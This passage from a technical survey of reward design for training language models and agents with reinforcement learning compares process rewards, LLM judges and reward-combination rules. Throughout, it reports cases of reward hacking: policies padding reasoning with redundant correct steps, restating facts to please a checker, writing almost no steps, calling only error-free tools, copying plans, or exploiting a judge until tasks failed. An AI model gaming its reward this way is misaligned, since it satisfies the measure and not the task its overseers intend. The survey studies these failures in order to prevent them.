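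A model with 3 billion parameters did better on all eight tasks when trained with this reward than with ordinary GRPO, by 2.2 points on GSM8K and by as much as 11.0 points on multiple-choice science questions. Each figure comes from a single run, and the full method also trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions. The training added up the step scores in each rollout, compared the total with the rest of the group, and applied one resulting advantage to all of the reasoning, so it did not separate good steps from bad ones within a rollout.

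### Language models as judges

A language model can score steps that have no exact check. It receives the task, the work so far and a rubric, and returns a verdict or a probability. Its judgment may depend on things unrelated to the step. Pan and colleagues mention that models used as judges can favour their own writing or an answer in a particular position.

*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a judge on agents in two benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in text form, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a specified product. In the first round of training, 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks had no successful rollouts, so outcomes alone gave almost no information about how to do those tasks.

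A closed commercial model then judged whether each step had made progress towards completing the task. The training program standardised the resulting probabilities and added them to the advantages. For a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the success rate on household tasks from 66.3% under GRPO to 90.0%, and on shopping tasks from 59.1% to 72.2%. The researchers did not tune the judge or give it any step labels, though they did not know what its training data contained. The judge cost less than $20 per household run.

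On the household tasks, the kind of action explained several times more of the variation in the judge's scores than the rollout's outcome did, even though the judge knew the outcome and could have given high scores to everything in a successful rollout. Actions that had no effect scored the same in successful and failed rollouts.

Sensible step scores can still train an agent to behave in the wrong way. This happened in WebShop, where the agent can succeed only by buying something. At the start, it often bought the wrong product, so the judge gave purchases low scores and searches high ones. When the researchers compared each action's score with the average for all actions, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. They solved this by comparing purchases with other purchases and searches with other searches, which encouraged better purchases without discouraging purchases in general.

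### Learning to judge steps from final answers

A model can become a better judge of steps even if its training data contain no step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called TIPS. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning about the solution, then labels each step as valid or invalid and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on this prediction, and is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole response, including the step labels. If checking steps carefully helps the model predict the outcome, training makes careful checking more likely.

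The step labels were tested on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that every step is right. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that calls every solution correct scores zero. The table compares TIPS with other scorers, including SCAN, which cleans up labels obtained by repeated completion, and ImplicitPRM, which derives step scores from the difference between two models' token probabilities.

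| Scorer | Training labels | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | none | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | none | 79.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted | none | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human step labels | 56.5 |
| SCAN, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | repeated completion | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | repeated completion and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |
| ImplicitPRM, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
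| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |

The models differ in size and training data, so the table can't be used to rank the sources of labels. Comparing TIPS with ImplicitPRM is more informative because they use the same base model. TIPS scored far higher with a small fraction of the data, and the reason seems to be its written reasoning. Training improved the model's F1 score by 13.9 points with reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it output labels alone.

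Their theoretical argument is weaker than the results. Let D be the true outcome, Y the true step labels, R what the model represents before reasoning, and Z the reasoning it writes. H measures uncertainty in bits, and I(Z; Y | R) is the information about the step labels that the reasoning adds. For an outcome error rate Pₑ with binary entropy H_b(Pₑ), they prove that

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

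The reasoning must therefore contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess in advance, the model predicts it well, and the step labels largely determine it. But the outcome is either right or wrong, so the right-hand side of the inequality is at most one bit. Reasoning could satisfy the bound by revealing only whether the solution contains an error. Identifying which of ten equally likely positions holds that error takes another 3.3 bits, which the inequality doesn't guarantee.

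One of their models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, showed this weakness. During training it quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its step judgments peaked early and then got worse. Fan, Cong and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise wrong solutions without finding the mistake. A version of the model that had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not have this problem. The researchers suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, which requires no step labels.

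TIPS also helped less with agents, where a task can fail because of something the agent failed to do. The 4-billion-parameter thinking model's accuracy at finding the first bad step rose from 43.7% to 49.1%.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses outcome labels differently, by assuming that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. Its model estimates the probability pₜ that an error has occurred by step t. The researchers first applied the assumption directly, taking the highest pₜ as the probability that the whole solution is wrong and training this value to match the outcome. The model learned to score only the full solution and gave uninformative values for partial ones. The full solution contains every step, so the model could predict the outcome from it without judging the earlier steps separately.

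Their method, LCA, uses a weighted average that favours high error probabilities but never ignores a step completely:

probability that the solution is wrong = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

The average is close to the maximum when α is small and close to a plain mean when α is large. Suppose the model gives the four lines of rollout C error probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is then 0.90 for α = 0.1 and 0.80 for α = 1. Because the final answer is wrong, training pushes the average towards 1. If α is 1, raising the error probability of the correct first line also raises the average, so the model may learn to mark a correct step as wrong.

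Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that minimising the training loss recovers the true step labels if α is small enough, but their main experiments use α = 1. They chose this value because it gave the best results on one part of ProcessBench, so the method still needed some step labels. With a 7-billion-parameter model, LCA's average F1 score was 40.2, slightly above the 38.1 of the best competing method they trained. LCA's F1 score is far below those of TIPS, but LCA has the practical advantage of scoring all steps in one pass without writing any reasoning.

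A right answer with flawed steps also violates the weakest-link assumption, because its outcome label implies that every step is correct. In another experiment, the researchers removed such cases by deriving the solution labels from human step labels. With α = 0.2, their method came close to the performance of a model with access to every step label.

### Correct sentences that add nothing

Even a reliable correctness score can reward steps that are true but useless. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, where they trained small models to answer questions about a supplied text. A separate model checked each sentence of the reasoning against the text. If the final answer was right, a sentence that agreed with the text received 1 and any other sentence received −1. If the answer was wrong, all of the reasoning received −1. The researchers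 use "faithfulness" to mean this agreement with the text, not whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal computation.

The checker agreed fairly well with human annotators. About 86% of its positive verdicts were right, and it found 83% of the cases that the annotators had marked. But the models could still earn the reward by restating facts. One question was which of two films, *Wild City* or *Codine*, had the director who was born earlier. The model repeatedly named the two directors, adding each time that this "aligns with" the text. It gave their birth dates, in 1921 and 1955, but did not compare them in its reasoning.

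To discourage this, Nie and colleagues introduced an information-gain penalty. For each sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence, which they call its anchor. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the checker accepts the new sentence, the program counts how many sentences so far have repeated the same anchor. For the L-th repetition, the penalty and the remaining score are

penalty = 0.2 × L

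score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × L)

The first repetition therefore scores 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth and later ones 0. A separate penalty applies when a response repeats sequences of words too often.

This rule can still encourage repeated sentences, because the training algorithm compares each token's reward with the average over all tokens in the group. If half of the tokens come from wrong answers and earn −1, and the others earn close to 1, the average is about 0, so the first four repetitions still have a positive advantage. The penalty works better when most answers are right and the average is high.

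The measured benefit was modest. With the penalty, 79.8% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answers agreed with the text, compared with 77.9% without it. Answer accuracy, measured by word overlap, was 62.3 with the penalty and 61.1 without it. These are averages over five runs with standard deviations of around one point, and on one of the five test sets agreement was slightly better without the penalty. Removing the penalty for repeated word sequences did more harm, reducing the two scores to 74.1 and 54.7, so literal repetition was apparently a bigger problem than paraphrase.

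Neither penalty would apply to "96 is an even number", because the line is new. Detecting that it is useless requires a measure of what it contributes to the answer, such as the progress scores above.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues saw the same failure in agents when they replaced their judge with a simple rule. An action scored 1 if it was valid, had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step with the same result, and 0 otherwise. The agent soon stopped trying actions that had no effect, but it looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects more often, since these actions satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds of training, it completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% under plain GRPO and 72.1% with the judge. Each figure comes from a single run.

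The problem was already known from mathematics. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues found that policies trained on the sum of process scores repeated correct but unnecessary steps. If "12 × 8 = 96" scores 0.9 each time, writing it five times adds 4.5 to the reward. The paper proposes two remedies that change how much each score adds to the reward, without trying to detect repetition.

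The clipping method subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. Good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose reward, so repeating good steps has no benefit. However, a policy may avoid losses by writing fewer steps. The other method, called delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next one. When these rewards are added up from any step onward, the later scores cancel and leave only that step's score, so adding more steps after it doesn't raise the sum. Intermediate potentials cancelled in the same way in the shaping theorem.

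### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Replacing the sum with a minimum also removes the benefit of padding. In the previous section, one solution had three correct lines and the right answer, and the other had eight correct lines and the wrong answer. If a scorer gives 0.9 to every correct line or answer and 0.1 to the wrong answer, the sums are 3.6 and 7.3, so the wrong solution scores higher. The minimums are 0.9 and 0.1, so the right solution scores higher. Repeating a correct line leaves the minimum unchanged, and adding a doubtful one can only lower it.

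*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train policies with a method called PURE. Each step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return. In the paper's experiments, training on the sum of process scores collapsed almost immediately. Training on the minimum reached about the same accuracy as training on final answers, with around 30% as many training steps.

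The minimum identifies the faulty step less precisely than the individual scores do. In rollout B, the correct 96, 81 and 27 all receive a return of 0.1, which is the score of the mistaken 29. Outcome rewards have a similar problem, but here the low return comes from a learned scorer that may be wrong.

It also favors short solutions, since every extra step is another chance of a low score. Cheng and colleagues found that some policies exploited the scorer by writing almost no steps. Adding verified final-answer rewards for about 10% of the problems reduced the reward hacking and produced their best model.

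## Combining step scores with the final reward

Most designers want to reward both the steps and the final answer, as in the best PURE model, so they need a rule for combining the two rewards. The rule matters most when the rewards conflict, such as when a policy gets every sub-answer right but the final answer wrong.

### Six rules applied to four rollouts

The pen problem shows how the rules differ. In rollout A everything is right, and in rollout B the three sub-answers are right but the final answer is wrong. Two new rollouts each have a wrong sub-answer. The answers in rollout E are 96, 81, 26 and 52, so the third sub-answer and the final answer are wrong. The answers in rollout F are 86, 81, 27 and 54. The first sub-answer is wrong, but the later steps proceed as if it were 96, and the final answer is right.

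In the formulas below, o is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. c₁, c₂ and c₃ are defined the same way for the three sub-answers, and s is the share of sub-answers that are right. P₁ is c₁, P₂ is c₁c₂ and P₃ is c₁c₂c₃, so each P is 1 only if every sub-answer up to that point is right.

| Rule | Reward | A (all right) | E (third and final wrong) | F (first wrong, final right) | B (only final wrong) |
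|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5o + 0.5s | 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Bonus only if the final answer is right | o(0.5 + 0.5s) | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Bonus only if the final answer is wrong | o + (1 − o)0.5s | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product | c₁c₂c₃o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix product | 0.5(P₁ + P₂ + P₃)/3 + 0.5P₃o | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Decaying weight, end of training | o | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

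The weighted sum gives credit for steps and final answers independently. With equal weights, a policy that always writes the right sub-answers but never the right final answer earns 0.5, the same as a policy that always answers 54 without any working. Training on this reward can therefore produce good steps without good final answers.

Giving the bonus only when the final answer is right reduces rollout B's reward to zero. This limits how much accuracy a policy can give up for structure and still gain reward, but some of that trade remains. A policy that writes all the sub-answers but reaches 54 only 60% of the time averages a reward of 0.6, more than the 0.5 for always answering 54 directly.

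If the bonus for right sub-answers applies only when the final answer is wrong, no rollout can earn more than one with a right final answer. A policy that is always right therefore earns the maximum reward, whatever intermediate steps it writes. The bonus can help a weak policy start learning, but it doesn't reward a successful one for continuing to write sub-answers. It can still favour the less accurate of two imperfect policies. Suppose a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one with right sub-answers earns 0.5. A policy that always writes right sub-answers and has 60% accuracy earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average, while one that answers directly with 70% accuracy earns 0.7.

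The plain product rewards only rollout A, so it doesn't distinguish between the other three. The prefix product does, because it counts correct steps up to the first mistake. It gives F nothing and B half of the full reward, whereas a bonus restricted to right answers gives F 0.83 and B nothing. The prefix product therefore teaches a policy to get the steps right in order, even if that means ignoring a right answer, while the restricted bonus teaches it to reach the right answer first and then improve the steps.

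Another option is to start with roughly the weighted sum and shrink the weight on the step scores to zero during training. Correct sub-answers then earn extra reward early on, but F and A receive the same reward late in training.

### How much weight the final answer needs

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, used a weighted sum to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to chain tool calls. To find the weather at the destination of someone's next flight, for example, the model has to look up the flight, extract the destination and pass it to a weather tool. The reward for a whole sequence of calls is

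R = format (0 or 1) + schema (0 to 3) + execution (0 or 1) + answer (0 or 5)

which the training program then scales to lie between 0 and 1. The format check requires a sequence that a program can parse, and a sequence that fails it earns nothing. The schema score covers tool names, parameters and data types, with deductions for mismatches. Execution counts only if every call runs without an error. None of these checks compares the sequence with a reference solution, so any valid route can earn the full reward.

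A correct answer is worth half of the total reward because smaller weights led to reward hacking. The model learned to produce valid calls that ran properly but gave wrong answers, and training stalled. Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, one is fully correct, one has valid calls but a wrong answer, and two fail earlier checks. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, the totals might be 6, 5, 2 and 1, and GRPO gives the second rollout an advantage of +0.73. If it is worth 5 points, the totals become 10, 5, 2 and 1, and that advantage falls to +0.14. The larger weight doesn't help when every answer in the group is wrong, because no rollout receives those points.

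Kulkarni and colleagues then removed parts of the reward and rescaled the rest. They tested the resulting models on 766 queries that needed up to six calls to tools the models had not seen in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward | All queries | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 5 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 66.2 | 94.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
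| Format, answer and execution | 63.6 | 87.3 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Format, answer and schema | 71.3 | 95.2 | 14.7 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 98.6 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Adding the execution reward alone made the model worse overall. In the training logs, Kulkarni and colleagues saw the model send most queries to a few tools that always ran without errors, whether or not they answered the question. The schema score presumably made this harder, since a call also had to match its tool's specification.

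The jump from 0% to 90% is large, but the percentages imply only about ten test queries at each of the two greatest depths, so 90% probably means nine out of ten. Before training, the model solved none of the queries that needed two or more calls, so a reward for format and answers would have produced mostly dead groups. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model to 79.6% overall, better than any of the partial rewards. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using detailed rewards when a model rarely succeeds than when it already succeeds fairly often.

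### Bonuses only for right answers

In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) at Apple and Duke University compared an unconditional bonus for correct sub-answers with a conditional one. They trained models to alternate between private reasoning and short public answers. A model might reason about the first part of a question, state what it found, then reason about the next part. The training data were logic puzzles and questions that combine several facts, both of which come with known sub-answers.

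The total reward is the sum of a format reward, a reward for the final answer and an intermediate reward:

intermediate reward = 1(C) × number of right sub-answers

The factor 1(C) is 1 if the final answer is right, the response follows the required format, and accuracy on the current training batch exceeds accuracy on the previous batch minus a small tolerance. Otherwise it is 0. This is meant to have the model learn the main task before it receives extra reward for sub-answers.

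They also tried different ways of calculating the bonus once the conditions held. It could depend on how many sub-answers were right, require all of them to be right, or give more weight to early ones. The table gives accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five test sets.

| Reward for sub-answers | Average accuracy | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.7% |
| Direct | 39.2% | 31.3% |
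| Conditional, partial credit | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Conditional, all or nothing | 48.9% | 51.3% |
| Conditional, more for early sub-answers | 50.1% | 53.3% |

The direct bonus did slightly worse than no bonus, while every conditional version did much better. Xie, Qiu and colleagues suggest that the direct bonus made it unclear which actions had earned the reward, and that the model may have favored correct sub-answers over correct solutions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the best conditional bonus raised the average from 70.4% to 74.3%.

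The comparison changes three conditions at once, so it doesn't show that requiring a right final answer was the important one. The batch condition has its own effect, because the same response can earn a bonus in one batch and none in another. It also made the bonus less common as training went on, so it acted something like a decaying weight on top of the restriction to right answers. The scores are probably also somewhat too high, since each method's score comes from whichever checkpoint did best on the test.

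The effect of the conditional bonus also depended on when the model stated its sub-answers. When it stated them between stretches of reasoning, the bonus raised average accuracy on four test sets from 34.6% to 44.9%. In a variant where the model finished all its reasoning before stating any sub-answers, the bonus raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 33.1%. The model may have used earlier sub-answers in its later reasoning, which would explain the difference, but the experiment didn't alter any sub-answers to check.

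Requiring a right final answer doesn't solve the problem of dead groups, because every bonus is still zero if every rollout fails. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book based on runs with one or a few graphics processors, therefore recommends giving partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero and requiring a right answer later, when the policy starts exploiting a reward with several parts. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

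### Bonuses only for wrong answers

Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, used the opposite condition to train agents that answer questions by searching documents. Before its first search, the agent writes a plan that divides the question into ordered sub-questions. It then reasons, searches and summarises what it has found for each one. The reward is

R = R_ans + 1(R_ans = 0) × (λ_fmt R_fmt + λ_plan R_plan)

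R_ans measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. R_fmt rewards the required layout, R_plan rewards following the plan, and the two λ values are weights. The extra rewards apply only if the answer shares no words with the reference. Qian and colleagues added this condition to avoid disturbing the training signal for rollouts that were already at least partly right.

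This condition creates a jump in the reward. If the format and plan rewards can add up to 0.2, for example, a completely wrong answer with a good plan earns 0.2, but an answer with an overlap of 0.1 earns only 0.1. The weights have to be small enough that a slightly better answer earns more than a worse one.

The plan reward measures the word overlap between each planned sub-question and the reasoning at the corresponding step. When the reward equaled the average overlap, the agent learned to copy its plan into its reasoning, even though the reward applied only to failed answers. Training collapsed after about 90 steps, and the score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. The researchers then gave the full plan reward for any average above 0.25, so that further copying would earn nothing more, and training remained stable.

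The benefit of the final version was modest. Removing the plan reward lowered accuracy on questions that required several searches by 1.7 percentage points for one 3-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for another. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

Agrawal and colleagues apply the condition to a whole group of rollouts. VeriGate uses only the final-answer reward if some rollouts succeed and others fail, and uses a process reward model if all of them fail. In the group of A, E, F and B, two answers are right, so the sub-answers would have no effect. If every answer in a group is wrong, each token receives the sum of the step scores from its step onward. The training program then normalises these sums across all the steps in the group. The researchers report that average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter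 model and about 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Using step scores only in dead groups keeps them from overriding a correct judgement of the final answer. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to every sum in a group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so a policy gains nothing from a trick that raises every sum equally. However, the proof doesn't cover a trick that appears in only some of the rollouts, and adding up positive scores still favours padding, as it did for the wrong solution with eight correct lines.

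### Products and prefix products

In a weighted sum, a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. A product prevents this when the components are useful only together. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, uses one to score the tool calls of an assistant for investment advisers:

correctness = name × coverage × parameter accuracy

The name score is 0 if the agent invents a tool that doesn't exist and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the required tools that the agent called, and parameter accuracy is a score between 0 and 1. If an agent invents one tool name but calls all the required tools and scores 0.9 for its parameters, the average of the three scores is 0.63, but the product is 0. An agent that invents no tools, calls half of the required ones and scores 0.8 for its parameters still gets partial credit, with a product of 0.4.

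Liu compared the product with a sum of the same scores on 500 queries from advisers. The model trained with the product made tool-call errors on 15% of queries and completed 88% of the tasks. With the sum, errors rose to 22% and completion fell to 80%, because the model learned to make up for wrong tools with good parameters. The sum did no better than a simple reward for success or failure, which gave 21% and 82%. Liu is the only author, and other researchers can't repeat the comparison because the test queries come from a private benchmark.

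Multiplying scores also makes errors in them more damaging. If a process reward model gives every step of a perfect solution 0.9, the product is 0.73 for three steps and 0.43 for eight. On hard competition problems, Agrawal and colleagues found that many correct solutions had low products. Multiplying is therefore safer when the scores come from exact checks, such as whether a tool exists, than when they come from uncertain judgments about many steps.

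The prefix product avoids the all-or-nothing result by giving credit for every correct step before the first mistake. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, use this general form for a problem with m sub-questions:

R = β × (P₁ + … + P_m)/m + (1 − β) × P_m × o

The weight β is 0.5 in the experiments, as in the pen example. The rule is meant to stop a policy from earning credit for later sub-answers that it guessed without solving the earlier ones. The drawback appears in rollout F, where one slip in the first line cancels the credit for everything after it, including the correct final answer.

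They use this reward only on hard problems. The policy first attempts each problem eight times in its original form. If fewer than half the attempts succeed, it tries again with a list of sub-questions in the prompt. Another program wrote these sub-questions in advance, and the scoring program hides their answers from the policy. In a test before training, the model was more likely to solve the main problem when it had a longer run of correct sub-answers. This supports using prefixes to measure progress, although easier problems would also tend to have both longer runs and more correct final answers.

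A further stage of training returns to the original problems and switches to a reward that is 0 whenever the final answer is wrong. For a right answer, the reward is the share of useful steps, multiplied by penalties for mechanical, redundant, reversed or mistaken steps and by a mild penalty for length. A language model labels the steps, but a fixed program checks whether the answer is right. F would now earn some reward and B would earn none. The order of the stages makes sense because the policy can't learn much from the second reward until it produces enough right answers.

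The table shows results for Qwen3-8B trained on two sets of problems. Accuracy is the average over four maths and science benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy, DAPO-Math | Tokens per answer | Accuracy, Big-Math | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 55.8% | 6,936 | 53.6% | 8,228 |
| Prefix product stage | 65.9% | 6,948 | 62.4% | 6,245 |
| Both stages | 66.4% | 5,815 | 64.8% | 5,994 |

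Most of the accuracy gain came from the first stage, while the second mainly shortened the answers and raised the share of useful steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prefix product, because the first stage also gave the policy sub-questions written by another program, which could have helped with a weighted sum too.

### Lowering the weight during training

Step rewards can help early in training and hurt later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, saw both effects when they trained an agent to edit film trailers. Depending on the task, the agent chose shots, put them in order, trimmed them to length, or added sound and transitions to a rough cut. The outcome-trained agent averaged more than 60 turns on this last task, called Fine Cut, and 30 to 40 on the others.

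A language model judged each turn, and the training program added the result to the advantage from the finished edit:

advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

In one run, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it was 0.5 for the first 20 updates, fell to zero over the next ten and stayed there. The table gives scores between 0 and 1 on tasks from films outside the training set. A rollout counts as cut off if it uses up its budget before finishing.

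| Training | Overall score | Choosing shots | Fine Cut | Tool calls per rollout | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Decaying process weight | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent looked at more frames, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often, all of which the judge had encouraged. But it often ran out of budget before submitting a result. Its score for choosing shots fell below the untrained model's, to about what an agent would get by selecting every shot.

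The WebShop agent in the previous section had a similar problem when it browsed more and bought less. In both cases, individual actions could be sensible while the agent put off the one that completed the task.

The agent kept much of the useful behaviour after the weight was lowered to zero. After 20 updates with no process reward, it still looked at 130 frames per rollout, compared with 84 after training on outcomes alone, and its reasoning was longer than with either of the other rewards. Behaviour can therefore persist after its reward is removed, at least for a short time, although the final objective does not directly reward it. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy throughout training, whereas a decaying weight restores the original objective only at the end, when the policy may already have settled into a worse strategy.

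Almost all of the gain over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. On the other three tasks, the average scores were 0.568 with decay and 0.559 without any process reward. In the untrained agent's Fine Cut rollouts, the judge rated 17% of turns as good and 36% as bad, whereas on the other tasks good turns outnumbered bad ones by more than three to one. This may explain the larger gain on Fine Cut, because a single advantage for the whole rollout is less informative when good and bad turns are mixed.

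Zhao and colleagues chose the period for lowering the weight after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong. A designer starting a new task wouldn't have this information and would have to watch for the process reward and the outcome reward to diverge. The researchers also evaluated each trained model four times, which measures variation between evaluations but not between training runs.

### Normalising rewards together or separately

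All of these rules produce a total reward for each rollout, which the training algorithm compares with the totals of the rest of the group. In GRPO, this comparison can hide which component earned the reward. Suppose a rollout gets one point for a right final answer and another for a complete set of right sub-answers. Within a group, a rollout with only the right final answer gets the same total, and therefore the same advantage, as a rollout with only the right sub-answers.

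Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a rollout the same advantage whether it gets everything right or only the sub-answers, if the group has two rollouts and the other earns nothing. Totals of 2 and 0 produce advantages of +1 and −1, and so do totals of 1 and 0. If the program instead normalises the two rewards separately and then adds them, the better rollout gets +2 in the first group and +1 in the second.

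A large penalty can also mask differences in the other reward components. Liu subtracts 10 points when the adviser's assistant breaks a regulation, while the other rewards add up to at most 3. If three compliant rollouts have totals of 3, 2 and 1, their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Adding a fourth rollout that is perfect apart from a violation, with a total of −7, changes these to +0.82, +0.57 and +0.32. The fourth rollout gets −1.70, as intended, but training also makes the worst compliant rollout more likely.

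Separate normalisation also has side effects, as the four pen rollouts show. The first row uses the weighted sum from the start of this section.

| Calculation | A | E | F | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | +1.26 | −1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 |
| Final answer normalised alone | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sub-answers normalised alone | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Normalise, then add with equal weights | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
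| Normalise, then add with half weight on sub-answers | +1.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With equal weights, separate normalisation gives F and B the same score, although only F has the right final answer. The share of right sub-answers varies only from 0.67 to 1, but dividing by its small standard deviation gives it as much influence as the final answer. Halving the weight of the sub-answer share makes F score higher again. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify tiny, meaningless differences between a learned judge's scores, so designers have to choose the weights again when they change the normalisation.

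Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, combine separate normalisation with credit for individual steps. Their method, SRaR, starts from a list of criteria for each problem. Some describe standard good reasoning, others describe known errors, and the rest describe unusually helpful steps. A language model decides which criteria a solution meets and which step each one concerns. The training program adds up the points for each step and compares them with the points for the same step number in other rollouts. Every token then receives

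advantage = normalised outcome reward + normalised criteria score of its step

The method was designed after an analysis of how often a single reward for the whole response misjudges its steps. In 1,000 sampled solutions, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

On six maths benchmarks, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 72.5% with SRaR and 69.0% with an earlier method that combined all the criteria into one score. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 75.8% and 73.1%. On a set of 30 competition problems, the smaller model produced 14 solutions in which the answer and every step were right with SRaR, and 10 with the earlier method.

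SRaR also reduced a form of reward hacking. The earlier method had trained the model to recheck and rewrite its work repeatedly, with an average of 25 self-correction phrases per response, compared with about one before training. SRaR lowered this average to 15 and reduced the share of responses that kept repeating themselves without making progress from 48% to 27%.

Separate normalisation contributed little to these results. When Xie, Zhao and colleagues merged the outcome and criteria rewards before normalising, average accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 72.1%. Removing the comparison between corresponding steps lowered the average to 56.8%. Without this comparison, the model kept earning points for things that every rollout did, and it eventually wrote its whole solution as one step.

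In the paper's formula, the criteria score is part of the advantage, so a rollout can raise its overall advantage by exploiting the criteria, despite the paper's claim that separate normalisation prevents this. If half of a group fails, each failed rollout has an outcome advantage of −1. A step in one of those rollouts with a normalised criteria score of +1.5 then has an advantage of +0.5, so training makes it more likely. This is useful if the step is correct, but training will equally reinforce an incorrect step if the judge mistakenly gives it the same score.

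The film-trailer agent is evidence of the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues normalised the outcome and process rewards separately, but the agent still exploited the process reward until they lowered its weight. Verma also lists GDPO, which handles each reward channel separately, among the ideas that failed. Handling rewards separately preserves information about what each rollout did well, but an agent can still exploit a faulty reward if its weight is high enough.

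## Keeping a message between modules meaningful during training

In most of the examples so far, one policy wrote both the intermediate steps and the final answer. Designers can also divide the work between modules, with one network sending a message to another. A person can inspect such a system only if the message keeps its ordinary meaning, and training on the final result can change that meaning.

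Suppose one network works out how many pens each person gets and sends the number to a second network, which doubles it to get the price of each share. If the first network starts sending 28 instead of 27, and the second learns to subtract 1 before doubling, the answer is still 54, so the outcome reward doesn't favour the old message over the new one. A designer who knows the correct intermediate answer can check the message against it, but many messages, such as a sentence or a search plan, have no single correct form.

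### French to German through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied this problem in an early controlled experiment with small networks. One network translates a French sentence into English, and another translates that English into German. The second network receives only the English, so any information about the French sentence has to pass through that message.

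The researchers first trained each network separately on transcripts of TED talks. They then trained the two together on Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages. The first network's reward depended only on the German:

task reward = log p(G | E)

Here E is the English message, G is the correct German caption, and p(G | E) is the probability the second network assigns to G, given E. The second network learned to make G more likely, so it adapted to whatever English it received. Lee and colleagues call the result "language drift", in which a message that starts as natural language loses its ordinary grammar or meaning.

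To limit drift, they added two terms to the reward:

reward = log p(G | E) + β₁ log p_LM(E) + β₂ log p_image(I | E)

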